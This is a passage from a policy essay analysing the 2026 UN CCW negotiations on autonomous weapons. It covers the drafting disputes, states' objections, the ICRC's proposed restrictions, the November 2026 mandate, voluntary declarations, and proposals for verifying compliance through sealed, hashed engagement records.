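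**Duties over the weapon's life.** The December draft called on states to conduct legal reviews, test weapons under realistic conditions, train commanders and operators, and guard against unintended bias and automation bias. The chair said the final report keeps a broad range of these measures, and Norway confirmed that they include measures against bias. The report also affirms that responsibility cannot be transferred to a machine. France said that more work is needed on legal review of modified systems, the technical side of testing, and how accountability would operate in practice.

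The December draft would have required states to ensure that a weapon's capabilities, limitations and likely effects "are understood". On 3 September the chair weakened these duties with a small edit, requiring only that they *can be* understood, because understanding is difficult to guarantee. A state might satisfy the new version by providing an accurate manual, even if no operator has read it.

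### Four terms that lasted one summer

The December draft does not contain the words "reliability", "predictability", "traceability" or "explainable", although Brazil told the preparatory meeting that references to the first three had been in all the previous versions. Its closest provision is that those responsible should be able to adequately anticipate and control a weapon's effects. Ireland placed three of the terms in the chair's text of 5 June, and according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the July draft required all four. These criteria were therefore a recent addition that failed, whereas the ban on unforeseeable effects had been in the text since at least the previous year.

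When presenting a revised draft on 3 September, the chair said some delegations objected to the terms because they were not agreed concepts in international humanitarian law and had no shared meaning (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). The chair added wording to explain what each term required, but by the next night the terms were no longer in the draft.

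The objection is reasonable for explainability, because testers and operators need different things from it. A treaty that required explainability without specifying for whom could ban a well-tested weapon or require nothing. The objection is much weaker for reliability, which engineers routinely measure, and for traceability, which largely means keeping records. The United States already requires the AI in its own weapons to be reliable and traceable. If its delegation shared the objection, it was presumably opposing an international obligation rather than the criteria themselves.

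### The objections of the United States, Russia and Turkey

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened widely supported provisions at the end. Besides the four terms, Human Rights Watch regrets the loss of references to design, development and ethics, and the narrowing from all international law to IHL alone. That narrowing matters if police or border guards acquire these weapons, because human rights law restricts force much more tightly than IHL does. Human Rights Watch still urged states to use the report as the basis for a treaty, which was sensible after a decade without one.

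American delegates described their concern as technical. On 3 September they said the text should state legal principles accurately and make clear which provisions were not law, which was delicate because states are party to different treaties. A week later they called the report a significant accomplishment and proposed several more years of work, with subgroups on legal and technical questions and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, expected autonomous weapons to reduce harm, and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control.

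Turkey put the most detailed reservations on record, hours before the adoption. It would accept the word "must" only for obligations a state already had, and it is not a party to Additional Protocol I. It said that references to human judgment should not imply constant direct control. It also said that nothing in the report should oblige a state to share source code or training data, or serve as a step towards a binding treaty.

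These positions have a serious argument behind them, since a treaty drafted around today's recognisers could forbid a future weapon that harms fewer civilians than the artillery it would replace, and a government that never joined Additional Protocol I has reason to resist taking on that protocol's duties through an expert report. But a new protocol would bind only the states that chose to join it, so the second worry justifies staying out, not preventing others from negotiating. Turkey's reading also leaves very little in the report, because if each "must" covers only a state's existing duties, no government has to change anything. An article from the Lieber Institute likewise finds that the report does little more than repeat existing IHL, although the article's title credits the UN with having given the world more time to understand these weapons.

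### The two rules the ICRC wants added

In August the ICRC urged states to adopt the July draft, and proposed two provisions that went beyond it.

One proposal would prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The wording echoes the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of unlawfully killing civilians, or fighters who are wounded or surrendering. It adds that police forces might adopt the weapons, that armed groups and criminals might acquire them, and that experience with other weapons suggests people would modify and misuse them.

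An army facing massed infantry attacks could argue that no civilians walk across the ground between two trench lines, and that mines and artillery already kill soldiers there without checking whether they want to surrender. This is the strongest case for autonomous weapons that target people, and it holds in some places at some times. It does not address soldiers who try to surrender after a drone has been launched, or the risk that the weapons will spread, since a cheap drone that recognises human shapes works as well in a town as between trenches. The ICRC's proposed ban would prohibit some lawful uses to prevent unlawful ones, as the mine ban did.

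The other provision would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, warships and military radars. A tank stays a lawful target, but a civilian bus used by troops may not. In the ICRC's example, the bus is carrying troops when the weapon is launched but may be back on its normal route when the weapon strikes. The December draft had a looser version of this rule, which limited use to "military objects", but the July draft dropped it.

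This provision would place moderate limits on armies. They could still attack the bus with a weapon whose operator picks the target and watches it. They could not send an autonomous weapon against a bridge or a commandeered warehouse, but both are usually fixed objects that planners can select in advance. The provision seems easier to accept than the ban on targeting people, partly because it matches how militaries say they mostly use these weapons now.

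### The Review Conference of November 2026

By September, 76 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, including 70 CCW parties, or 55% of the membership. In October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations, with 163 states in favour. A similar resolution had received 156 votes in 2025 (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). That one called on the parties only to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations" (UN General Assembly). Support therefore grew slightly while the request became considerably stronger. However, states risk little by voting in favour, because General Assembly resolutions do not bind anyone.

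The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November. Campaigners wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol within one year, according to Human Rights Watch (2026), and seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed starting treaty negotiations. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* quotes the conference's president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thoni, as saying that participants agreed on "develop" instead.

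Under a decision made early on Saturday 21 November 2026, the experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 they are to recommend what legal form the instrument should take, which could be a binding protocol, according to *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026).

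Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", but admitted that the secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument finished by the end of 2026. Thoni shared her view and stressed that the parties had finally agreed to produce an instrument. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down and complained that states had shut civil society and observers out of many of the discussions.

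Both readings fit the text. The new mandate is for an instrument and sets a date, whereas the old one was only for elements of an instrument. That is progress for a body that in 2021 could agree only to spend ten more days considering proposals. But the decision rule has not changed, so the governments that rejected the word "negotiate" in 2026 can also reject "binding" in 2028. Austria had warned in September that another mandate for discussion would not settle the outstanding issues, and Panama had doubted whether one was worth the money. The more pessimistic reading looks better supported, mainly because nobody reported any sign that Russia or the United States had changed position on whether the instrument should be legally binding.

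States that want a treaty could leave the CCW and negotiate through the General Assembly or on their own, as others did for landmines and cluster munitions. According to Stop Killer Robots, more than 95 countries voiced support for a treaty during the November conference. They could probably agree on much stricter rules, including the ICRC's two. Singapore argued against this route in September, saying that a treaty would hardly be effective if the main producers and users of these weapons did not join. South Africa, which wants negotiations, also cautioned against moving them out of the CCW.

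The landmine treaty partly supports each side. It stigmatized landmines well beyond its membership, but Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left it once they felt threatened by Russia. An autonomous weapons treaty without the major powers would face the same pressure, probably sooner, because its members would be giving up a weapon whose value is still rising.

### Voluntary commitments

A researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute argues in Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that states have options other than a treaty or nothing. Switzerland and Norway have said they could accept an instrument that combines binding rules with guidelines.

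The main voluntary text is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed. These states agree to test military AI rigorously, train the people who use it, let their own defence staff audit its methods, and be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration covers decision-support software, which the CCW talks leave out. It has no inspectors or penalties, and Russia and China have not endorsed it.

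In the same month, the Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). About 60 countries backed the statement from the 2024 summit in Seoul. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed, and the United States and China did not. This was a poor result, because voluntary texts are supposed to attract the powers that refuse treaties. The texts may still help ministries that want to adopt good practice but lack a model to copy.

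### Checking a rule about software

Even if states agree on a binding protocol, inspectors could not check for autonomy from orbit as they can count missile silos. A drone that waits for an operator's approval and one that attacks without it may be physically identical and differ in a single software setting. An inspector who reads the code can't be certain it will still be in use the next day, because an army can update a thousand drones overnight. Turkey's refusal to share source code suggests that few states would let inspectors read it at all.

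Sceptics argue that verification normally warns a state when a rival is breaking out of an agreement, but with autonomous weapons the breakout could take minutes. The need for testing partly answers this objection. An army that had never tried its drones in autonomous mode would not know how often they hit the wrong vehicle, and finding out takes trials, training and range time, which intelligence services have some chance of noticing. This answer is weaker in a long war, when an army can test its drones on the enemy.

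Two physicists, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, suggested in 2013 that inspectors should check what happened in particular attacks and leave the software alone. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, they proposed that armies keep a sealed record of every engagement. It would work roughly like this:

1. During an attack, the control station records what the operator saw and did, and the order that authorised the attack.
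2. A computer calculates a hash from the record. This is a short code that changes completely if anyone alters even one frame of the video, and from which nobody can reconstruct the record.
3. The army keeps the record secret and passes the hash, with the time, to the treaty's inspectors.
4. If another state challenges an attack, the army shows the inspectors the record. They calculate the hash again and compare.

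The method is good at detecting some kinds of cheating. If an army edits the video after killing civilians, for example, the hashes won't match. Secrecy is less of an obstacle than it would be for source code, because the army reveals only the few records that somebody challenges. Inspectors could also read in the record how long the operator spent on each target, instead of relying on anonymous interviews like those in which Israeli officers described spending twenty seconds per target with Lavender.

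An army could also fail to file a record. If it makes 1,000 drone strikes and files nothing for the 50 that no human approved, journalists and investigators who independently document 100 of the strikes, chosen effectively at random, should find about five without a hash. The chance that they find none is below 1%. Missing records are therefore fairly easy to detect, as long as outsiders can establish that the army carried out the strike and used a weapon the treaty covers. The army will deny this by claiming that the damage came from a shell or from the enemy.

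False records are harder to guard against than altered ones, because a hash proves only that nobody changed a file after sealing it, not that the file was true. An army could let its drones attack by themselves while a soldier at a console pressed "approve" just to create a record of human approval. Tamper-resistant recorders inside the control stations would make this more difficult, but the army owns the stations and has years to tamper with the recorders. Faking records for thousands of strikes would require a great many people to keep quiet, which may be a better safeguard than the cryptography.

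Gubrud and Altmann's proposal also suits a simpler rule than the one now under negotiation. They wanted to show that a person had controlled each use of force. A two-tier protocol would permit a Harpy to select which radar to attack within limits, and the control station could seal only the order, the target profile, the area and the time. Only the weapon would hold a record of whether it stayed within those limits, and that record seldom survives the strike. Inspectors could confirm that a commander had set lawful limits, but they would have to look for the wreckage to learn whether the weapon had stayed within them.

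No draft proposed anything close to this. The December text asked each state to investigate its own incidents, and on 3 September the chair shortened the last paragraph on accountability so that it would not interfere in internal matters. An army could start keeping sealed records without waiting for a treaty, since it would want them if it were falsely accused of a strike.
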